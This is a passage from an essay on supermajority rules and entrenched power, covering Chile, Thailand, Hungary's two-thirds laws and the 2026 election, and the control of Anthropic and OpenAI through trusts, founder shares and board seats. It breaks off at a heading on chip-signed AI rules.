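A supermajority rule protects only minorities large enough to block a proposal. In both Chilean bodies the losing side was too small to do so, although it represented a large part of the electorate. A higher threshold might have forced a broader compromise, or it might have prevented either body from finishing a draft. In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer studied constitutions from 1900 to 2015 and argue that new ones tend to strengthen liberal democracy when they come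 from an agreement among elites with different bases of support. Neither Chilean draft came from such an agreement.

The amended 1980 constitution therefore remains in force, but for a different reason than in the 1990s. Most voters wanted a new constitution in 2020, but most then rejected each of the two proposed drafts. Both referendums on the drafts were decided by simple majority, so a minority could not have blocked either one.

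### Thailand's appointed Senate

Thailand's military took power in 2014 and wrote a constitution that let 250 senators, whom it appointed, join the 500 elected members of the House in choosing the prime minister. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes. With every senator's support, a candidate could win with 126 House members, about a quarter of the House, while a candidate with no senators needed about three-quarters.

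Pita Limjaroenrat's coalition therefore fell short in 2023 with its 312 House seats. His Move Forward Party had finished first, with 38 percent of the vote and 151 seats. After his defeat, the second-largest party left the coalition and formed a government that included parties close to the military. The senators influenced who governed without having to choose the prime minister themselves, because blocking one coalition gave its members a reason to join another.

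The senators' power to vote on the prime minister ended in May 2024, when the constitution's five-year limit expired. Candidates from different occupations then voted among themselves to choose a new Senate of 200. It has no vote on the prime minister, so the House alone elected Paetongtarn Shinawatra to the post in August 2024.

The new Senate can veto constitutional reform. An amendment needs a majority of the two houses combined, including at least one-third of the senators (67), so 134 senators can block a change that every member of the House supports. In a February 2026 referendum, a majority of Thai voters supported writing a new constitution, but this did not remove the Senate's veto.

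### The case for guarantees

The best argument for these arrangements, which few people would defend as fair, is that without them there may be no democracy. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. They argue that a democracy survives only if every group able to overthrow it has reason not to.

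An example shows how a guarantee could provide that reason. Suppose landowners have property worth 100 and expect an elected government to take 60 of it. A coup would be expensive and might fail, but on average it would leave them with 50. Democracy would leave them with 40, so they support the coup. If the constitution prevents the government from taking more than 30, democracy leaves them with 70 and they accept the election result. The majority also gains if the coup would have left it with neither the 30 nor the vote.

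Chile is one of the main cases behind this argument, which the political scientist Barry Weingast makes in *Capitalism, Democracy, and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2015). Levitsky and Ziblatt cite his account of Chilean landowners who feared for their property under the socialist president Salvador Allende and supported the 1973 coup. In 1990 Pinochet still commanded the army and had threatened to act if anyone touched his men. According to Country Studies, the vetoes probably eased the transition in the short term, because the right and the armed forces would otherwise have resisted it much more. Montes and Vial doubt that Pinochet could have stopped the return to democracy, but add that nobody could be sure at the time.

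This argument justifies protecting groups according to the damage they can do. Rodriguez and Weingast write of protecting groups "with the power to disrupt the constitution". The argument gives no reason to protect a poor or unpopular minority that could never threaten a coup, however badly the majority treats it. It also gives powerful groups a reason to exaggerate how dangerous they would be without their guarantees.

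### Countries that gave up their guarantees

Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such concessions can help a country become democratic, but deny that it must keep them. When Norway became fully independent in 1905, it had limited suffrage, indirect elections to parliament, extra seats for rural areas and an indirectly elected upper chamber. It removed these one at a time, first introducing direct elections in 1906, then universal suffrage in 1913, and finally abolishing the upper chamber in 2009. New Zealand, Denmark and Sweden abolished their upper houses between 1950 and 1970. All of these democracies survived, as Britain's did after the House of Lords lost its veto.

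These cases show that a democracy can be stable without guarantees of this kind, but not that removing them is safe everywhere. Countries usually abolish such guarantees when the groups behind them have become too weak to resist or no longer feel threatened, so abolition tends to happen where it is less risky. None of these countries took protections away from an army that had recently governed by force.

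Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that strong conservative parties, low inequality and the ability of the wealthy to move their money abroad make defeat less frightening. That fits Weingast's basic idea that democracies must limit what losers stand to lose. Levitsky and Ziblatt disagree with Weingast over whether this requires appointed seats and minority vetoes. In rich countries with those other protections, the evidence favors their view that it doesn't.

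Chile is a closer test than Norway because its dictatorship was recent. It removed its appointed senators, two-seat districts and highest thresholds slowly and with the right's agreement, and it remained a democracy. By 2005 the army had new leaders, Pinochet had lost his influence, and right-wing politicians had learned that they could compete in elections. Chile's experience shows that these guarantees can become unnecessary within fifteen years, but we can't tell from it whether the country could safely have abolished them in 1990.

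### Guarantees with an end date

If a guarantee is useful mainly during a transition, its designers can give it an end date. After apartheid, South Africa guaranteed minority parties cabinet posts for a limited period. The Thai senators' vote on the prime minister also had a time limit. Chile's appointed seats had no end date, so abolishing them required a three-fifths vote in a Senate where the appointed senators could vote.

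A guarantee that lasts until it is repealed survives deadlock, so its beneficiaries need only a blocking minority to keep it. If it has an end date, deadlock lets it lapse. To renew it, the beneficiaries have to assemble enough votes, which means persuading some of the people it was designed to restrain.

An expiry date has to come early enough to limit the power it applies to. Thailand's House has a four-year term, so a five-year limit let the senators vote for prime minister after two general elections, in 2019 and 2023. A temporary power can also have lasting effects. The Thai Senate approves appointments to the Constitutional Court, whose judges serve seven years, and that court dissolved the Move Forward party in August 2024.

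A group that expects to lose everything when its guarantee expires may also act while it still has the power. An end date is therefore most likely to work if the group can find other protection in the meantime, such as a party that can win elections or courts it trusts. Chile's right had such a party well before it gave up the appointed senators.

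## Two-thirds laws in Hungary

Chile's military government passed its supermajority laws before it had to face the voters, and an elected party did something similar in Hungary. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's national-conservative party, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without help from the opposition. It then put many areas of policy under laws that only another two-thirds vote could change. Fidesz had enough seats to meet that threshold, but the next government might not be able to change the laws if it won a smaller majority.

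### How 53 percent of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, which can amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote. *Governing Without Being in Power?* (Bakó, 2022) explains that two-thirds requirements were supposed to guarantee compromise after the end of communism. Probably no one expected a single party to win two-thirds of the seats.

The electoral system made a two-thirds majority more likely than it seemed. In *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of Hungarian constitutional law, traces the problem to 1989. Voters cast one vote for a local representative and another for a party list. The largest party could win most of the local seats with a modest lead, and the list seats did too little to compensate the other parties. In 1994 the Socialists won 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent of the vote, and with their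 coalition partner they held 72 percent of the seats.

To reassure people who feared this majority, the coalition amended the constitution to require a four-fifths vote of parliament for any complete rewrite. But a two-thirds vote could repeal this requirement. It was not self-stable in Barberà and Jackson's sense, because a party with two-thirds of the seats had the votes and a reason to remove it. Fidesz repealed it one month into its term, according to Mandiner's *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny* (2013).

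By the 2010 election, a financial crisis and a scandal over lies about the budget had discredited the Socialists. Their former coalition partner did not run a party list, and two new parties competed for the remaining votes. Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats.

### What the majority changed

Fidesz amended the constitution twelve times in its first year. It then wrote a new one in private, gave parliament nine days to debate it, and passed it in April 2011 without opposition support. Levitsky and Ziblatt list Hungary among the countries where a majority used its power to weaken its opponents. Fidesz packed the Constitutional Court, redrew electoral districts in its favor and rewrote the laws on campaigns and the media.

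The new electoral system has 199 seats, 106 for local districts and 93 for party lists. The districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and the larger ones tended to be in opposition areas. One study found that if Fidesz and the left-wing opposition won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead. Fidesz also abolished the second round in the districts, so a candidate could win with far less than half the vote if several opponents divided the rest.

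Another change, called winner compensation, gave the leading party extra list seats. Suppose candidate X beats candidate Y by 400 votes to 200. Under the old rules, Y's party could add Y's 200 losing votes to its list total. Under the new rules, X's party can also add 199 votes, because X needed only 201 to win. Scheppele calculates that this gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022. Without them, it would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority each time.

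| Election | Largest party | Share of list votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

The vote shares also reflect unequal campaigns. In 2022 the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his program, and international observers judged the election unfair.

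The two-thirds majority also let Fidesz overrule the Constitutional Court. In 2013 parliament amended the constitution to include several provisions that the court had struck down. The same amendment barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

### Cardinal laws

A cardinal law is one that parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of all members, or 133 of 199. If no more than 55 of the 89 opposition members attended, a government with 110 seats could amend a cardinal law alone, but it could not amend the constitution alone.

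Hungary had such laws before 2010, and other European countries have similar ones. Fidesz greatly expanded the scope of Hungary's. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, counted more than 50 references to cardinal laws in the new constitution. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) groups these laws into about 35 areas. Some, such as elections and the courts, concern the democratic process. Others include taxes, pensions, family policy and the management of state property.

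The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) accepted a two-thirds requirement for the core of fundamental rights, judicial guarantees and parliament's procedures. It objected to requiring two-thirds for family, social and tax policy, because elections matter less when the winners cannot change policy by simple majority. Levitsky and Ziblatt later made a similar distinction between the democratic process and ordinary legislation.

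A cardinal law could protect an unfair arrangement even in elections. The electoral law set the boundaries of every district, so changing one required a two-thirds vote. Populations shifted, but parliament did not carry out the redistricting that Hungarian law required in 2018. By 2022, 25 of the 106 districts exceeded the 10 percent limit on size variation that international observers recommend. Fidesz had the votes to correct this but chose not to, and a new government with only a simple majority would have needed opposition votes.

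Bakó argues that the two-thirds rule made little sense as a way to force compromise once one party could meet it alone. If Fidesz had wanted the rule to keep serving that purpose, it should have raised the threshold. Keeping it at two-thirds let Fidesz change the rules but would prevent an opposition that won a smaller majority from doing the same.

### Officials who outlast a government

Fidesz also appointed its allies to offices with long terms. In 2012, *Hungary’s Illiberal Turn* was already warning that these officials could veto the decisions of future governments. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, gives the dates on which some of the terms were due to end:

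| Office | End of term |
|---|---|
| Chair of the Fiscal Council | 2029 |
| President of the supreme court | 2030 |
| President of the media regulator | 2030 |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 |
| Head of the State Audit Office | 2034 |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 |

A government elected in 2026 serves until 2030. The Constitutional Court's 15 judges had twelve-year terms, and only five of those terms would end in that time. Choosing a successor to any judge would take the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament. The same rule applied to choosing the chief prosecutor and the president of the supreme court.

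Long terms can make judges and auditors more independent of the sitting government. But when one party chooses all of them and its opponents cannot replace them, long terms can also extend that party's influence after it loses an election.

### A budget that a simple majority could not pass

The Fiscal Council shows how these rules could work together. Its three members were its chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. Parliament could not adopt a budget without the council's approval. Two members were enough to withhold approval if the budget would push public debt above 50 percent of GDP or increase a debt already above that level.

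Suppose a new government has 110 of the 199 seats. It proposes a budget, and two council members refuse to approve it. The government cannot wait for their terms to end, because parliament must adopt a budget by March 31. If it misses the deadline, the president may dissolve parliament and call an election.

The government also cannot abolish the council's veto, because the veto is in the constitution and the government is 23 votes short of the 133 needed to amend it. Rewriting the main tax rules or redrawing the electoral districts also requires a two-thirds vote. The government must therefore offer a budget that the council will accept, win over 23 opposition members, or risk an early election under its predecessor's rules. A government that fears a veto will change its plans in advance, so the council can influence a budget without blocking it.

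### The 2026 election

On April 12, 2026, Fidesz lost to Tisza, a center-right party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member who had entered opposition politics two years earlier. Turnout was 79 percent. Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, and the far-right party Our Homeland won the other six.

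Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won a two-thirds majority with almost the same share of the vote. Most of the smaller opposition parties had withdrawn to avoid splitting the vote against Fidesz, which made Tisza the largest party in a system that heavily rewards the largest party. Végh (2026) observes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz lost under the system it had designed to stay in power.

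Tisza used its majority quickly. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. The same amendment abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, as Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026) reports. Fidesz had given the office broad powers to investigate people suspected of being under foreign influence.

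A larger amendment followed on July 13. It removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom Tisza accused of failing to defend the constitution under Orbán. It also brought back a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15, including the court's president, on September 1. According to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), the amendment abolished the Fiscal Council's veto and substantially reduced the number of subjects that need cardinal laws. For example, parliament can now change the basic rules of the pension system by simple majority. Gizińska lists tax policy, public finances and the management of state assets as other subjects affected by this change.

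The July amendment took effect six days after parliament passed it, although Scheppele had expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to stall the most important reforms. In August parliament elected a new president, András Baka, with 140 votes. Most of the Constitutional Court's judges kept their seats, however, and Tisza dropped a plan to change the status of independent regulators, which can still issue decrees. The government planned to start work on a new constitution in the autumn.

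Organizations that had criticized Fidesz also criticized these changes. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the removal of the president and the head of the Constitutional Court to Fidesz's methods and warned that the plans lacked due process. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, supported restoring the rule of law but asked for more time for public consultation. Sulyok complained to the Venice Commission that parliament was using a constitutional amendment to dismiss one person. The commission's experts were due to consider the case in October, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

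The amendment also barred anyone who has served 12 years or three terms in parliament from running again. Gizińska calculates that this excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election. The limit applies to every party, but a new party like Tisza has far fewer long-serving members. A two-thirds majority can remove unfair rules and disadvantage its opponents in the same vote.

### Was Fidesz entrenched?

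Orbán lost the 2026 election even though he still controlled the electoral rules. Scheppele's 2022 claim that he could "remain in power indefinitely" as long as he controlled those rules was therefore too strong. Orbán's party had held office for 16 years, but this depended on a divided or unpopular opposition.

The result is weaker evidence against the claim that Fidesz had entrenched its laws and appointments. Bakó was wrong to think the opposition very unlikely to win two-thirds of the seats, but her analysis of what would happen to a government with a smaller majority remains untested. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, it would still have had a comfortable majority but could not have passed the July amendment without votes from another party.

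Two of Fidesz's methods had worked against each other. Cardinal laws would constrain the next government only if it fell short of two-thirds of seats, but the electoral system made two-thirds unusually easy to reach for whichever party came first. Fidesz had designed both for a situation in which it always came first.

Tisza's victory also leaves open how long Hungary's return to democracy will last. Scheppele cites research on countries that recovered from democratic decline in the last thirty years, which found that in 90 percent of them another decline began within five years.

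### Do checks prevent democratic decline?

Fidesz's rise might seem to support the view, associated with Weingast, that stable democracies need strong limits on majorities. The political scientist Kurt Weyland's *Populism's Threat to Democracy* (2020) offers some support for this view. He compared populist governments in Europe and Latin America and found that they destroyed democracy only when institutions were weak and the leader had overwhelming support, which came from either an acute but resolvable crisis or an exceptional economic windfall.

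In 2010 Hungary was in a severe economic crisis, and a single two-thirds vote in parliament could change its constitution. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority that year with 53 percent of the vote, because the electoral system gave it a disproportionate share of seats. It kept that majority in 2014 with 45 percent.

Other research suggests that the kind of check matters. In *Safeguarding Democracy* (2017), Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm used global data from 1975 to 2015 to study how power-sharing institutions affected whether democracies survived. Institutions that constrain whoever holds power, such as independent courts, helped democracies survive whether or not they were recovering from civil conflict. Guaranteed representation for particular groups, such as ethnic quotas, helped only after a conflict. Federalism and other ways of dispersing power made democracies less stable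 after a conflict.

These findings fit Levitsky and Ziblatt's argument better than a general case for more vetoes. But they come from comparisons between countries, and the conditions that keep courts independent may also help democracy survive in other ways. Hungary's Constitutional Court also could protect the democratic process only until one party had enough seats to change the constitution and choose the judges.

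One barrier that Levitsky and Ziblatt recommend is requiring two successive parliaments to approve a constitutional change. Hungary had no such requirement. A second vote after the 2014 election would have given voters a chance to stop the new constitution. But Fidesz could have rewritten the electoral law before that election, so the delay would have helped much less unless it also applied to the electoral law.

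### Two-thirds of seats and two-thirds of voters

A threshold can be easier to reach in seats than in votes. British Columbia's 60 percent rule applied directly to votes in a referendum, whereas Hungary's two-thirds rule applies to seats in parliament, and parties have met it with between 45 and 54 percent of the vote.

The same distinction applies to blocking a change. Stopping a constitutional amendment takes 67 of the 199 seats. In 2026 Fidesz won well over a third of the vote but only 52 seats, so it could not block one. We can compare this with a parliament that divides its seats in proportion to the list votes of the three parties that won any:

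| Party | Actual seats in 2026 | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 141 | 109 |
| Fidesz | 52 | 79 |
| Our Homeland | 6 | 11 |

If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza could still have governed alone, but it would have been 24 seats short of two-thirds, and Fidesz could have blocked every constitutional amendment by itself. Fidesz would also not have had a two-thirds majority in 2010, so it could not have written these rules alone.

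Unlike Hungary's electoral system, Chile's two-seat districts made supermajorities hard to reach. To judge how much agreement a change rule requires, we therefore need to know how votes become seats as well as what fraction the rule sets.

Tisza now wants an electoral system that makes it unlikely for any party to win two-thirds of the seats, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). This would make it harder for the next party that wants to rewrite the constitution alone to do so. It would also make the existing rules harder to change, including those that Tisza has added. For example, the July amendment created an office to recover stolen public assets, and parliament elects its leaders by a two-thirds vote for six-year terms. If Tisza changes the electoral system while many subjects still require a two-thirds vote,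 its own rules could be harder to remove than Fidesz's were.

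## Who can change the rules at an AI company: Anthropic's trust and founder share

Hungary's cardinal laws were hard to amend, even for a government that had just won an election. Anthropic can easily amend the rules for its AI model Claude, but no one else can, and the people who control the company are hard to replace. Their control matters because revising Claude's constitution can change how later versions of the model behave.

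### How Claude's constitution changes

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that parts of the document will probably look wrong in hindsight and that it intends to revise them as its understanding improves. The company asks Claude models for comments on the text but does not commit to a vote, a waiting period or anyone else's approval before a change. When the parties that direct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The company says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it does not claim special wisdom.

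Since a revision needs no supermajority, Anthropic can quickly correct its drafters' mistakes, but it can just as quickly remove a protection that users value.

Shareholders and trustees influence the constitution only indirectly. They elect the board, the board supervises management, and executives and staff decide how to train and deploy Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a revision, they would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace executives.

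### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Normally only a company's stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must also consider a stated public purpose and the people their decisions affect. When it described its new governance structure in 2023, Anthropic argued that this form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

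The Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to fill that gap. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors and would later let them elect two and then three. They must use this power to make the company balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

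Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new board members.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment. It wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo under pressure but possible to correct if the design proved faulty, so it allowed three ways to amend it:

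- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority. After that, they could have picked directors who would approve whatever they proposed.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would by then have more experience with the trust and the stakes would be higher. The trust therefore became harder to remove over time, the reverse of a guarantee with an end date, such as the Thai senators' vote on the prime minister.

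### The 75 and 85 percent thresholds

Accounts of the trust often mention thresholds of 75 and 85 percent. They come from an older version of Anthropic's charter, the document that sets out its classes of stock and their powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post written in 2024, quotes the clause. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust's powers either in one combined vote or in three separate votes:

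| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined vote:** all voting shares except the trust's | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes, all required:** founders' common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A investors' shares | Majority | 50% |
| Other investors' voting shares | Majority | 75% |

From November 2025, opponents of a change could defeat it in the combined vote with just over 15 percent of the votes. To block the change, they also had to defeat it in one of the separate votes, for example by holding more than a quarter of the founders' shares.

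Changing the charter required the approval of at least 75 percent of the board as well as the stockholders. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block an amendment. Once the trust had elected three of the five, those directors could block an attempt to abolish the trust even if every stockholder supported it.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that a stockholder supermajority could act without the trustees. The blog post suggests that the statement may refer to the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

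Another threshold may have weakened the trust. In some earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by investors. The trust's majority of three directors out of five, or 60 percent, would have fallen short. An unpublished agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether they included something as important as dismissing the chief executive.

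Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that the 61 percent rule was gone and found nothing in the new text that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes of shares and the trust's consent. The 75 and 85 percent figures therefore describe an earlier arrangement.

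The company's stated purpose has changed too. According to Willison (2026), the purpose in the 2021 charter included developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit, the wording the trust now has to uphold.

### The founder share

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, describes a single new Class F share to be issued to a company owned by seven co-founders. This founder share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. The Class A shares sold to the public carry the other 49.9 percent, and issuing more of them does not reduce the founders' majority.

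Some of the largest investors have no general vote. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both in nonvoting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Any four of the seven founders control the founder share, because a majority of them decides how to cast its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). By the figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. Four founders who together own about 6 percent can thus win a general stockholder vote even if the other three and every public investor oppose them.

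The founders can lose this control if they are evenly divided. For example, if one has left and the other six split three to three, the founder share's votes follow the split among the Class A votes, so a larger group, the ordinary stockholders, decides. In most of the political cases, deadlock preserved the status quo instead.

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. One of the trust's seats has an additional approval requirement, which can lead to an employee vote. Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The trust has a majority only if it fills all four of its seats, including the one with the extra requirement.

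A vacancy can have the same effect. One of the directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. That cost the trust its majority, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The following counts apply when all seven founders and all seven directors take part. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

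| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| General stockholder vote, including the election of three directors | 4 of 7 founders | 4 of 7 founders |
| Appointment of a new trustee | 3 of 4 trustees | 2 of 4 trustees |
| Ordinary board decision | 4 of 7 directors | 4 of 7 directors |
| Revision of Claude's constitution | Anthropic's management | 4 of 7 directors, by overruling management |

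Nothing in the table requires the consent of anyone outside the company and the trust. The constitution also has no blocking minority in the usual sense, because a director who opposes a revision needs three other directors to stop it.

### How these powers can end

The founder share ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. In an earlier report, which appeared in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Reuters said the minimum applied to co-founders "or their successors". If successors count, the share could continue after the founders' careers end.

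Even without the founder share, investors could not quickly take over the board. Its directors would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win several annual elections to replace every director. The trust would also keep its seats, since its Class T share has no expiration date.

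After studying the prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can still override the trust if the employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On his reading, the trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. If he is right, until then the trust's board majority is a weaker check than it seems, because the people it is supposed to check can help remove it.

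This would be a very different failsafe from the one Anthropic described in 2023, when outside investors could supply many of the votes needed to change the trust. Employees know the company better than most investors and may care more about its mission. But they work for some of the founders, and many have money at stake in its success.

In early October 2026, the public could not see two documents that would settle how secure the trust is. These were the trust agreement, which loops presumed to contain a way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust, and a voting agreement that might commit the trust to choosing certain directors. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed the prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. Outsiders could learn from the charter how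 many directors the trust elected, but they had no way to check how many votes were needed to dissolve the trust.

The political cases have no close parallel to this secrecy. Chile's opposition knew how many votes it lacked and could bargain for them. Anyone who wants to change Anthropic's trust, or rely on it, needs the same information.

### The case for protection from investors

Anthropic's main argument is about externalities, a transaction's effects on people outside it. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot negotiate with an AI company. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, most of the victims may never have done business with its developer. Directors who answer only to stockholders have too little reason to prevent such harm, and Anthropic argued in 2023 that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology.

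Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Its example of a proper intervention was making sure that executives test future models for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else. Morley and colleagues similarly argue for a legal structure that commits the company to safety while letting it earn profits for investors.

The prospectus extends the argument to the founders, whom it calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It notes that Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generators, to save its computing power for research and safety. The company also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. These decisions suggest that its leaders will give up some revenue for other goals. But Anthropic made them before the founder share existed, so they do not show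 that the founders needed it.

Founder control is not obviously bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with a promising company may find it easier to demand extra votes, which would produce the same pattern. The returns also don't measure whether these companies treated the public well.

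Overruling stockholders is also different from overruling an electorate. Stockholders vote in proportion to their shares, so rich investors count for more than poor ones, and most people have no vote. When the founders defeat the other stockholders, a minority of owners prevails. Calling this minority rule in the political sense would be misleading, because a stockholder majority has no special claim to decide how Claude should treat the public.

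### The case that a few people are entrenched

Critics reply that protecting a company from investors does not make it accountable to anyone else. Wise calls a controlling group of seven "concerningly small" and objects that public stockholders must take the founders' stewardship on faith. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but warns that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

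Investors sometimes want what the public wants. The Reuters report gives the example of Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds special voting shares. For years Meta resisted stockholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety, then in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Protection from stockholders may have helped the company ignore a warning. Anthropic's argument is strongest where profit and safety conflict, and weaker where a harmful product would also hurt investors.

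Law professor Jesse Fried has criticized a similar arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that belonged to Unilever but kept a board with independent powers. He told Fortune (2026) that its directors "couldn't easily be removed" however much they harmed the parent company. He objects on behalf of the owners, who are harmed by decisions they cannot reverse. Giving Anthropic's stockholders more power would address his objection but would do little for a user who dislikes a change to Claude.

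The trust is supposed to represent the wider interests that stockholders might neglect. How well it does this depends on its trustees, who Mowshowitz thinks look suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety. In October 2026, the only original trustee still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization. The four who had left included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI safety research group. Shah's fellow trustees were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

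The trustees' independence also depends partly on their own choices. They pick new trustees by majority vote and can renew one another's terms without limit. They must give advance notice of appointments to a board committee whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of the seven founders. This gives a founder a chance to object before the trustees decide, but not a veto.

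The trust and the founders limit each other because neither can elect the whole board. A founder who wanted to abandon the company's safety commitments would face four directors whom the founders did not choose. This is an advantage over a company that one person controls, but it protects the public only when the two groups disagree. If both support a harmful change to Claude's constitution, nobody else has a vote that could stop it.

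### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the right to appoint and remove every director of the company that runs the business. The foundation owned only about a quarter of that company. Its directors fill vacancies on their own board, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

A majority of the foundation's board can therefore replace all of OpenAI's directors, while Anthropic's trust can replace at most four of seven. This gives the foundation more formal power than the trust. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all of OpenAI's directors also sat on the foundation's board, so a foundation board that replaced them would mostly have been removing its own members from the company's board.

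Formal power can also fail when a board tries to use it. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The employees had no vote, but the company could not operate without them. Anthropic's trust might face the same problem if its directors dismissed a popular founder.

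Users have no vote in either company. Anthropic has experimented with public input into a model's principles, but it is not obliged to follow the results. Dissatisfied users can switch to another company's model, which puts some commercial pressure on both developers. People cannot switch if they never chose to use Claude or ChatGPT but their employer, doctor or government relies on one of them.

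## Proposed vetoes over AI rules: chip updates, treaties and review boards

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their models' rules without outside consent. Several recent proposals would require such consent for other decisions about AI, such as which training runs a chip will carry out or whether a university may license research that could end up in weapons. None would let outsiders vote on how a model like Claude treats its users, but they are detailed enough to work out who could block a change and what would happen if those deciding disagreed.

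### Chips that accept only signed rules

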